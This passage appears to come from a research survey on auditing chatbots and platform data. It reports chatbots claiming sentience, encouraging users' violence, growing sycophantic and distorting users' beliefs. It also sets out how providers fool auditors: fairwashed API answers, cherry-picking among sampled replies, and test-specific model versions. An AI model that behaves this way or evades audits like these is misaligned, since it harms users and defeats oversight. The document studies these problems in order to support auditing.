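Users can give researchers conversation records that companies won't release. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through a paid survey platform, asked them to request their data and paid $5 for each conversation history. They received 825,000 turns, each a message and its reply, from December 2022 to January 2026. The files include the time of each message and the model that answered, but the researchers don't list system prompts or filter actions among the fields.

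An export covers a donor's whole history, so donors can't pick their most flattering conversations as easily as when they share single chats. They could still delete some before exporting. Donors are also unusual users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and 61 percent of the donors were men.

Role play and personal topics make up a larger share of the donated records than of OpenAI's. Role play accounted for 6.4 percent of donated conversations and mental health for 5.7 percent. In OpenAI's study, games and role play accounted for 0.4 percent of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9 percent. The categories don't match exactly, one study counts conversations and the other messages, and the donors were heavy users. Any of these could explain the gap, but outsiders can't find out which without access to OpenAI's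 data.

Researchers can also recruit a browser panel, in which volunteers install an extension that saves what appears on their screens. This can capture details that an export leaves out, but it misses anything volunteers do in a phone app. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used an extension more simply, to export people's Character.AI conversations and let them remove sensitive parts before uploading. The study also compared the 237 people who donated with those who declined. Donors had used the chatbot for longer, disclosed more to it and were more often single, while people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. An audit based only on the donors would therefore make users look worse off than they are. The researchers applied a statistical correction that models who donates, but such corrections rely on assumptions that the data can't fully test.

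Moore and colleagues sought out extreme cases. They collected 391,562 messages from the chatbot logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. They defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used Gemini 3 Flash to label every message. On a sample of 560, its labels matched those of the human majority 78 percent of the time.

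Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 percent of their messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent of those cases. Users expressed thoughts of violence towards others in 82 messages, and the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged the violence, 17 and 33 percent. All 19 participants said they had been harmed, so the study can't show how common such conversations are, or whether the chatbots behaved differently with users who were not harmed.

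### Effects that build up over months

Full histories let researchers follow the same person over time. Among Karnam and colleagues' participants, the share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40 to nearly 70 percent between May 2024 and mid-2025. Over a similar period, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language rose from 30 to around 60 percent, while the way users addressed it changed little. This suggests that ChatGPT was changing more than its users were. However, the researchers counted words such as "I" as human-like, so some of the increase may be a harmless change of style.

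Tests that start a new chat for every question can't detect gradual changes in a user's beliefs across many conversations. Neither can studies that examine each conversation separately, however many they include. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But privacy restrictions limited the study to one transcript at a time. If someone's beliefs shifted slightly in each of 200 conversations, every transcript might look harmless.

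Long records don't establish causes on their own, because the user, the model and the user's circumstances all change together. Auditors can isolate causes by combining records with tests. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real context from 38 users and compared models' answers with and without it. Adding a memory profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percent more prone to excessive agreement. Because the question was the same with and without the profile, the added context must have caused the increase.

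### Checking a log against written rules

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and some violations are visible only when someone compares two entries that are far apart in the log. Suppose the chatbot in the invented log must not give betting tips to anyone who has said they are under 18. A's two conversations break that rule only when read together.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, propose splitting the work between a language model and a logic program. The model labels each entry with simple facts, such as *minor* (the user says they are under 18) and *tip* (the reply gives a betting tip). The auditor writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events:

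□(*minor* → □¬*tip*)

The symbol □ means "from now on, always", → means "if, then", and ¬ means "not". So the rule requires that after a user says they are under 18, no reply gives a tip.

The program reads one user's entries in order and keeps track of what the rule still requires. After A's first entry, where *minor* is true, it adds the requirement □¬*tip*. At A's second entry, *tip* is true, so the program reports a violation and lists the two entries that caused it, which it can connect only because they share a pseudonym.

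A log can also leave a rule undecided. No finite log can show a violation of the rule "If the chatbot promises a refund, the customer must eventually get it", because the refund might still come after the log ends. The program therefore reports each rule as "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet decided", and an auditor who wants a verdict on refunds has to add a deadline.

Alamdari and colleagues proved that the program never wrongly reports a rule as satisfied or violated, provided the labels are perfect. They then tested it with imperfect labels from language models, on logs of AI agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and did science experiments in simulations. When small models labelled the entries and the program applied the rules, they found violations more accurately than the largest models that judged whole logs by themselves. Giving those judges the correct labels didn't reliably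 help, which suggests that they had trouble with order and timing. In a separate test, smaller models began to fail once two related events were about 10 steps apart. The best models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps for a simple rule but not for a complex one.

Labelling real conversations is harder than labelling moves in a simulation. When Moore and colleagues checked the 133 messages their model had labelled as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. An auditor who applied a rule to the unchecked labels would have started with 51 false cases. Some standards, such as that a chatbot should be "respectful", also can't be reduced to simple facts.

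### Why removing names is not enough

The same details that make logs useful to auditors can expose the people in them. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 22 percent of turns, and health was the most common topic of conversation. Anthropic takes its definition of anonymous data from draft European guidelines. Under that definition, the data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, match other information about that person, or support a specific conclusion about them.

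The usual first step is redaction, which replaces names and places with general labels such as "[PERSON]". The remaining text can still reveal a lot about the user. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed every message that a model had flagged as containing an explicit self-description. They then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess each person's country, gender and age group. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the clues to country and gender were in the first 5 percent of a history.

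Country was probably the easiest to guess, since a user who writes in Portuguese is likely to be the Brazilian, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names. Each inferred trait narrows the search for a person whose town or job also comes up in the chats, though country and gender alone don't identify them. Wrong guesses can also do damage. The model mistook half of the women for men, so a company that used such guesses to target advertising, or an auditor who used them to test for discrimination, would have badly distorted data.

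Consent is also difficult because conversations are often about other people. In the donated histories, 12.8 percent of turns mentioned family or friends. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude to judge a partner or relative and received verdicts such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". A user can donate such a conversation without the partner's consent or knowledge. Researchers can't realistically ask everyone a donor has mentioned, so Karnam and colleagues instead keep the records on secure servers, do not share them, and plan to delete them within three years of the project's end. These limits protect third parties but prevent other researchers from checking the findings.

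Summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, using invented medical chats as targets. An attacker who planted conversations in the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom could recover the target's illness from the published summaries in up to 65 percent of cases. The model that checks summaries for private information missed major leaks.

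Anthropic considers such an attack impractical. An attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations or what its research question was, and the planted chats would have to be picked at random from an enormous volume of traffic. The company also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the pilot's results, and they could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit considered only outsiders working from published data, while giving more researchers access means that some people will know a study's design in advance. Their experiment shows that several layers of filtering can all fail at once, though not that any real user's data has leaked.

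### What privacy protection costs the auditor

A **secure room** lets approved people analyse detailed records without taking them away. OpenAI used a version called a data clean room to compare its message categories with users' jobs and education. It released results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If auditors can read the conversations inside, they lose less detail than with any other option here. But whoever runs the room decides who enters and what can be taken out, and readers of the audit have to trust passages they can't see.

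Aggregation, as in Anthropic's Clio, protects users by hiding small groups of conversations, but this can also hide serious failures, which are often rare. If a tool suppresses groups of fewer than 50 conversations, a dangerous reply that 40 people received will disappear or merge into a broader category. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of these cases. Anthropic also draws a new sample for each study, so outsiders can't follow anyone over time.

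Adding noise to results gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Clio lacks. *Urania* (2025) proposes a system for summarising chatbot use with differential privacy, the technique that Zaccour and colleagues tested on group totals. Totals for large groups remained useful, but noise distorts rare events and long histories more. If the total privacy allowance is ε = 1 and the auditor wants 20 counts, the simplest accounting gives each count ε = 0.05 and an average error of about 20 conversations, enough to hide the five or so that broke Anthropic's election rules.

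That calculation hides the presence of a single conversation. To hide a person who may have contributed up to 100 conversations, the noise must be 100 times larger, and the average error grows to about 2,000. The auditor can reduce this error by asking fewer questions or using fewer conversations from each person, but the second option removes the long histories that make gradual effects visible.

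## Theory of audits in which the company controls the answers

Noise added for privacy distorts an audit by a known amount. A company can also distort an audit deliberately, by giving the auditor better answers than its users get. Computer scientists have worked out when an auditor can detect this, mostly for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

### What answers from an API can prove

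Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender treats two groups equally. Let *f*(*x*) be the decision that a customer with details *x* actually gets, and *a*(*x*) the answer that the lender gives when the regulator submits the same details. The regulator cares about the gap

*d*(*f*) = share of group 1 that *f* approves − share of group 0 that *f* approves,

but can only calculate the same gap for *a*, over the set of applications it submits. The lender passes if the calculated gap is within a permitted limit ε, and it is honest if *a*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every application in the set. In this notation, fairwashing means that *f* breaks the limit and the lender chooses *a* so that it appears to comply.

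To fairwash an audit, the lender has to know which queries come from the regulator. It often does, because regulators usually announce their audits and an API built for auditors identifies whoever uses it. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that the regulator then can't detect fairwashing from the API alone. An audit that no set of answers could pass would be pointless, because every lender would fail it. In any other audit, the lender can send a set of answers that passes, and the regulator has nothing to compare it with, however many queries the regulator sends. The swapped-answer experiment by Goyal and colleagues had the same outcome when the probe saw only decisions.

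The lender may need very few false answers to hide a gap in approval rates between two groups. Changing one decision in a group of *n* people moves that group's approval rate by 1/*n*. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) derives from this that hiding a gap *d* takes at least (|*d*| − ε) × *n*ₘᵢₙ false answers, where ε is the largest gap the law permits and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the test. If the regulator submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, the law permits a gap of 5 percentage points and the true gap is 8, six false answers are enough. If only 40 of the 400 applicants are women, two are enough.

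API answers that show a violation are still useful, because a lender has no reason to make itself look worse than it is, but compliant answers show the regulator only that the lender could produce them for those questions.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

A regulator might also ask the company to explain its decisions. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows that a single explanation can't establish that a decision was lawful. It compares the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their shoes.

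The proof divides the system's data about a person into features the company may use and features it may not. It also assumes that explanations are logical: if a reason explains one rejection, the system must reject everyone to whom that reason applies. To hide discrimination, the company makes the decision with its real system, then invents a second rule that uses only permitted features and gives the same result for this person, and explains that rule instead. Such a rule is easy to find. Every rule that accepts the person has an opposite that rejects them, so half of all possible rules based on permitted features fit the decision.

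An auditor can expose a company's false claim that it used only permitted features by finding two people who share those features but get different decisions. For example, if a bouncer says he turned someone away for wearing white shoes, he should turn away everyone else in white shoes. Every discriminating system has at least one such pair, because a system discriminates only if changing the forbidden features alone would change some decision.

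Finding a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records and swapped four sensitive features between real profiles: employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25 percent of cases, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27 percent. At those rates, an auditor needs about 107 or 1,700 pairs to have a 99 percent chance of finding a contradiction. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9 percent.)

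This search is the résumé test from the older audit studies, and it works only if the decisions are genuine. A company that recognised the second applicant as a test could give both applicants the same answer.

### Estimates that survive a later change

Even a company that answers truthfully can change its system after the audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) looked for an estimate that would remain valid after such a change, provided the new system still gave the same answers to the regulator's questions.

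This theory assumes that the regulator knows what kind of model the company uses, such as a linear formula, but not its settings. Each answer rules out some models of that kind. The regulator keeps asking until the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining models differ by at most 2*e*, where *e* is the error it can accept, and then reports their midpoint. The company can switch to any of the remaining models, and its gap will still be within *e* of the reported value.

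Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret threshold, and the regulator has a list of 1,000 applicants. The regulator asks whether the lender would approve the applicant with the middle income, then asks about the middle applicant in whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Ten questions reveal where the threshold falls on the list, and therefore all 1,000 decisions. The lender can't change any of these decisions without contradicting an earlier answer or using a different kind of model.

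Random questions don't give this protection. Suppose the model can produce any pattern of decisions, and the regulator checks a random half of one group. Its estimate will probably be accurate at the time of the audit, but the company can then change the unchecked decisions and move the group's approval rate by as much as 50 percentage points.

Choosing the best questions takes too much computation for most realistic models, so Yan and Zhang also propose a more practical method that needs somewhat more questions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends the approach to several groups. Each query combines one person from every group, which is meant to inform auditors about fairness without letting them reconstruct the model.

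These guarantees weaken as models become more flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. In the lending example, one answer settled many decisions because they all depended on a single threshold. A very flexible model can in effect memorise a separate answer for each applicant, so its answer for one applicant doesn't guarantee its answer for any other.

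Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far this lets the company widen the gap in approval rates between two groups of *s* people each. Let *N* be the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, counting rejections in the favoured group and approvals in the other. If the regulator can check *B* people, the company can still widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group approved, *N* is 1,000. Even if the regulator picks the best 400 people to check, the gap can grow from zero to 60 percentage points.

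That is a worst case, in which the company cares only about widening the gap and can build any model it likes. In experiments with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases in the gap. The regulator can also ask new questions later, which will reveal the change unless the company recognises them as a test.

### Using secret knowledge of the right answers

An auditor who roughly knows the right decisions may notice when a company's answers look wrong. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of this idea in which the auditor has a set of cases with known correct outcomes, such as posts that a moderation system should clearly allow. A competent system should get most of these cases right, so the auditor suspects manipulation if the company's answers differ from the correct ones by more than a threshold τ.

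The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because a company that knows them can look for answers that are both fair and accurate enough, and send those. Public benchmark datasets therefore offer no protection against a company that is willing to cheat.

If the company doesn't know the cases, its best strategy is to change as few of its real answers as possible. In geometric terms, a list of *n* answers is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Plausible lists form a ball of radius τ around the correct answers, and fair lists form a flat surface. The company replaces its real answers with the nearest fair list, and the auditor catches it if that list is outside the ball.

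The auditor's chance of detecting the lie depends on the distance δ from the centre of the ball to the surface, which reflects how unequal the correct answers are. If δ equals the ball's radius τ, the surface only touches the ball and the auditor almost always detects the lie. If δ is zero, the surface passes through the centre, so moving the company's answers straight to the surface brings them closer to the correct ones, and the auditor never detects the lie.

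The method therefore works best where true outcomes differ between the groups. But there, a company that sincerely equalised its approval rates would also depart from those outcomes and could appear to be lying. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that an honest company's answers are always inside the ball.

The researchers also simulated companies that predicted employment from US census data or recognised features in photographs of celebrities, and found that these companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers increased the number of secret cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide fell towards zero for recognising smiles. That task is easy, so good models all have similar accuracy and the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three results the researchers plotted, some unfairness stayed hidden however many secret cases the auditor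 had.

### Comparing the API with the public product

Instead of correct answers, an auditor can collect the answers that ordinary users get, as a mystery shopper would. In a 2023 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied a regulator with two sources, the company's API and pages scraped from the public product. The API is convenient, but the company may falsify its answers. Scraped pages take longer to collect and may lack some of the information, but the researchers assume that they are genuine because the company can't distinguish the regulator's program from a user.

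The two sources often contain different kinds of data, so the regulator needs to know what one implies about the other. The researchers call this link a proxy. How much the regulator can do depends on its quality:

| Proxy | What scraped data reveal about the API's answers | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The exact answer an honest API would give | Check any answer, or do the audit without the API |
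| Intermediate | Some information, with errors | Sometimes detect manipulation or reach a verdict without the API |
| Poor | Nothing | Only trust the API |

With a perfect proxy, the regulator can convert scraped pages into the answers an honest API would have given. With enough pages, it can run the same calculation on those answers and get the same result. So if the regulator can check an API completely, it doesn't strictly need the API. If an audit depends on information available only through the API, the regulator can't check all of that information against the product.

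The researchers illustrate this with a simulated video platform. Its API reports each creator's total views and earnings, and its website shows the views and pay per view for every video. The regulator can calculate each creator's earnings from the website's data, which are therefore a perfect proxy, though real platforms seldom publish pay rates. The platform secretly pays a third of its 1,000 creators ten times as much per view as the rest. The regulator requires the more popular creator to earn more in over 80 percent of pairs, and the true figure is 77.6 percent. If the platform understates the earnings of a fifth of the favoured creators, the API's data pass the test, but the website's data still give 77.6 percent.

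Those false entries concern about 7 percent of creators, so checking 44 creators at random would give the regulator a 95 percent chance of finding one. But checking a creator means scraping all their videos. If each has 50 videos, the regulator must scrape 2,200 pages. It can reduce the work by using the API for its main estimate and scraping only enough pages to check a sample. With a fixed query budget, though, every query it uses for checking makes the main estimate less precise.

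An imperfect proxy can still be good enough for a verdict. In another simulation, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The API received each person's sex, but the website received only a name, from which the regulator could guess the sex correctly 69.1 percent of the time. The rate of positive predictions for women was 0.252 times the rate for men based on the API's answers, and 0.360 based on the website's answers and the guessed sexes. The second figure is much too high, but both are far below 0.8, a common threshold for discrimination in US employment practice.

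### How many comparisons reveal a lie

Suppose the two sources should agree exactly, the company has falsified a share *m* of the API's answers, and the auditor compares *k* answers at random. The chance that all of them match is (1 − *m*)ᵏ, so the auditor finds at least one discrepancy with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

If the company has falsified 2 percent of its answers, 100 comparisons will find a discrepancy with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Raising that to 95 percent takes 149 comparisons. One discrepancy is enough to show falsification, since an honest company would produce none. The auditor must choose the comparisons at random and keep them secret, because a company that knew which answers would be compared could falsify only the others.

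Real sources rarely agree exactly, because a page may have changed between the two queries or the auditor may have matched the wrong records. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues handle this with a binomial test in a revised version of their paper, *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. The auditor calculates a number of discrepancies that an honest company would rarely exceed, and suspects manipulation only above that number.

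If answers are yes or no and honest ones disagree at a rate *q*, falsifying a share *m* of answers raises the disagreement rate to *m*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *m*)*q*. With *q* at 5 percent and *m* at 2 percent, the auditor should expect 6.8 discrepancies in 100 comparisons instead of 5, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The table shows how quickly the test loses power when there are 100 comparisons, 2 percent of answers are falsified and the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent.

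| Ordinary disagreement | Discrepancies needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 87% |
| 1% | 4 | 34% |
| 5% | 10 | 14% |

With 5 percent ordinary disagreement, getting back to 87 percent takes about 1,300 comparisons.

The test also depends on who supplies the figure for ordinary disagreement. If the company persuades the auditor that 6.8 percent is normal, perhaps by blaming delays in updating the API, the auditor will mistake its 2 percent of false answers for expected errors, and more comparisons won't reveal them. The revised paper proves this and recommends that auditors estimate the figure from independent sources, such as censuses or surveys, and never from data the company provides.

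A company that chooses its false answers carefully is also likely to be harder to catch. In the paper's simulation, an income model discriminated against women, and the company passed its audit by changing some of the women's rejections to approvals. The paper reports that an audit with 127 comparisons caught the company 70 percent of the time when it changed a fixed share of the rejections, but only 37 percent of the time when it changed those closest to approval. The paper's formula implies a detection rate near 100 percent in the first case, so the ranking of the two methods is more informative than the exact figures.

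All of this assumes that the scraped pages are genuine. A platform that recognises the auditor's accounts can show them a compliant version of the public product as well, and the two sources will then agree. Auditors can make this harder by changing their internet addresses and imitating ordinary users, but they can't rule it out.

### Hiding which questions count

The auditor can also stop the company from learning which answers matter. Godinot and colleagues were motivated partly by a Reuters report that Meta had tracked Japanese regulators' searches for scam advertisements and deleted what those searches would find. Their 2026 protocol uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which one:

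1. The auditor and the company agree on a large list of cases.
2. The company records its answers to all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor secretly picks some of the cases at random and retrieves only those answers.

The company doesn't find out which cases the auditor picked, and the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. The method is fast. Each retrieval from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

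The company can still falsify answers throughout the list, so the auditor includes some "canaries", cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, for instance from the public product. If the company falsifies a share *m* of the answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability *q*, then an auditor using *k* canaries detects the falsification with probability 1 − (1 − *qm*)ᵏ. The factor *q* adjusts the earlier formula for canaries that the company recognises.

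Hiding the selection forces the company to falsify many more answers, because the list is longer. But the auditor's chance of picking a false answer depends on the share of answers that are false. That share rises because the company can't know whether the auditor's random sample will be unfavourable. To be reasonably sure of passing, it has to falsify enough answers to shrink the gap by more than the law requires.

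In calculations with three datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that hid half of its unfairness. This probably overstates the benefit, because the calculations assume the company gives enough false answers to pass 80 percent of the time, and a company might be able to do that with fewer. In one dataset, where the smaller group made up only 8 percent of the cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries.

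### Why chatbots are harder

Most of these results assume that a system always gives the same answer to the same question, but chatbots don't. Yan and Zhang's condition that later answers must match the audited ones therefore has no clear meaning for chatbots, and the regulator can require only that the probabilities of different answers stay the same. Contradictory explanations are also weaker evidence, since two identical applicants might get different decisions by chance. An auditor's secret list of correct answers is of little use for open-ended requests that have many acceptable replies.

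Comparisons with the public product also lose much of their power. Wang and colleagues put repeated questions to chat websites, and their results imply about 5 percent ordinary disagreement, the worst row of the table above, before any comparison with an API. An auditor can measure this disagreement without the company's help by asking the public product the same questions twice.

An API and a chat app often differ for innocent reasons, so finding a difference between them does not show that the company is lying. To tell an innocent difference from a lie, the auditor needs to know how the company configured each version, and the company controls that information.

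Because a model's outputs are random, a company can also mislead an auditor without forging anything. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a certain question 10 percent of the time. If the company generates two replies whenever the auditor asks through the API, and sends a harmless one if there is one, the auditor will see a harmful reply only 1 percent of the time. A cryptographic proof that the right model wrote each reply would not expose this, because the right model did write it. Asking the question 100 times through both the API and the public product could expose it, since the auditor should get about one harmful reply from the API and about ten from the public product.

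## Faulty data releases and ways to check a release

In most documented cases of faulty data, the evidence points to a software error, or to a rule or decision that the company made for reasons other than deception. Mathematical models of dishonest audits, by contrast, assume that the company intends to deceive. Errors and decisions of this kind can still spoil a study, because researchers are seldom warned about them. The cases fall into four groups: missing records, altered records, data from an unrepresentative period, and tests of a version that the public never used.

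### Missing records

Social Science One, a research consortium, hosted a Facebook dataset that covered every web link users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. For each link, it gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning. In September 2021, Facebook announced that the US figures omitted everyone whose political leaning it could not detect, about half of its American users. Researchers had been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Facebook told them that data from other countries appeared to be sound. The researcher Fabio Giglietto found the error by comparing the dataset with Facebook's published report on popular content, as Feinberg reported in the *Independent*.

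Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran one of their studies on the corrected figures in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10 to 7 percent. Their main conclusion, that the dataset exaggerated how much fake news people read, still held. The dataset includes only links with at least 100 public shares, which overrepresents fake news because users are more likely to share it publicly than other links. In a representative panel from the ratings company Nielsen, the fake-news share was only 2.5 percent. The known threshold therefore distorted the figure more than the unknown error did. The error also made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests it was not deliberate.

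Outsiders can notice missing records more easily when they already have a list of what should be there. AI Forensics, a European non-profit group, had about 260,000 TikTok videos from donated viewing histories and looked them up in TikTok's research API, which supplies data to approved researchers. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that the API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them and gave no reason. The researchers had to scrape TikTok's website to find out which of these videos were still public, and about 36 percent were not. Some of the other failures came from a bug. The researchers had requested videos in batches of 100, and a deleted video could make the API leave out public ones in the same batch. After repeated attempts, about one in eight of all the donated videos was public but unavailable through the API.

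Part of this gap resulted from TikTok's documented policy of excluding videos by Canadian creators, although the documentation's introductory page used Canadian videos as an example. The API also left out almost 10,000 advertisements, as well as videos from TikTok itself, without a documented reason. One of TikTok's videos, in which the chief executive responded to a US bill to ban the app, had more than 30 million views. The researchers found no explanation for about a fifth of the 70,239 videos.

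A platform's rules about what counts as public can remove even more. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran two automated accounts set to follow politics, one on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 recommended posts and looked for them in the companies' research APIs, which returned about half of the Instagram posts and three-quarters of the TikTok posts.

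For much of the study, Meta gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49 percent of the Instagram posts came from smaller accounts. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 1,000 and then 100 followers, which would exclude 11 percent and 2.5 percent of the same posts, respectively. On TikTok, the gap may have arisen mainly because posts disappeared. By 4 March 2025, 23 percent were no longer online, including 46 percent of political posts and 21 percent of others. The study used one account per platform, so these shares may not hold for other users, but the researchers' explanation for the Instagram gap is convincing because follower counts account for nearly all of it.

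Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that have left the platform, and TikTok makes them refresh their data at least every 30 days. A researcher who complies may later be unable to show what a release originally contained. This matters because records can also disappear from the research tool itself. A New York University team found that thousands of posts from around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had disappeared from CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook offered to researchers, according to NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool*.

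### Altered records

A release can include every record and still contain errors. Philipp Darius and his collaborators collected social media posts from about 400 political parties before the 2024 European elections. Darius (2024) reports in *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* that some of the TikTok figures looked odd when the team read through them, so they used a scraper to compare a sample with what TikTok showed its users. TikTok's API reported far too few views and shares, and it added the number of people who had saved a video to the number of comments.

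Anyone who used those counts to measure a party's reach would have underestimated it. TikTok repaired the API by July 2024, after Darius and others reported problems. He advised researchers to re-collect their data from March to July, and thought TikTok should warn everyone who used the API in that period. He suspected the API was reading an outdated or incorrect database, and nothing in his account suggests TikTok intended the fault.

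Some alterations affect one group more than another. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, tested TikTok's API on 6,373 videos by 14 American and British creators. The API supplied transcripts for only about 10 percent of the content, more often for videos by American men. A researcher who searched the transcripts for a topic would therefore find a disproportionate share of videos by American men, and might conclude that these men talked about the topic more than the other creators did.

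Research APIs also leave out context. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 data fields that Meta sent to the user's browser and 100 that its research API supplied. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record content warnings or limits on sharing. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether a post spread slowly because few people liked it or because Meta had restricted it.

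### An unrepresentative period

Accurate records can mislead if the system was behaving unusually when the company collected them. In an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023, Meta and a group of academics gave a random group of Facebook users a news feed in reverse chronological order from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They compared it with Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed.

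During the experiment, however, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the *Science* study did not report these changes. Using Facebook's dataset of web links, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24 percent from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021.

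The random assignment still made the comparison fair for those three months, but the result is harder to apply to ordinary times. The fall began on 3 November and overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If people viewed news at a steady rate and the temporary changes caused the whole fall, Facebook's normal algorithm would have cut untrustworthy content by about 32 percent, not 41. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge in election rumours may have masked part of the fall.

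Meta made these changes on purpose, but there is no evidence that it made them to influence the study. Critics object that the academics' publications did not mention the changes. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues in its abstract that the omission raises fundamental questions about the reliability of the data. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not have known that the ranking system changed halfway through the study. Bagchi and colleagues observe that the academics had registered their plans in advance, whereas platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. The exact timing of most of the 63 changes is still secret.

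### A different version

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare replies from two anonymous models and pick the better one. In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick entered the ranking in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta also released the model's weights, and users soon noticed that the public version lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

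Meta had submitted a version it had customised to appeal to human voters. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they published more than 2,000 of the comparisons (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Meta had put "Experimental" in the submitted model's name, and the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions (heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). But of all these cases, this one has the best evidence of intent, because Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

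Companies can also raise a score by testing many versions and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a 95 percent margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, purely by luck. A fresh test of the winning variant would remove this advantage.

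Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied in *Our response* that any company may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. They have since tightened their policy, which was updated in April (Arena, 2026) and requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it submits before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Someone still has to detect the difference, and statistical substitution tests can help.

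### Comparing a release with donated records

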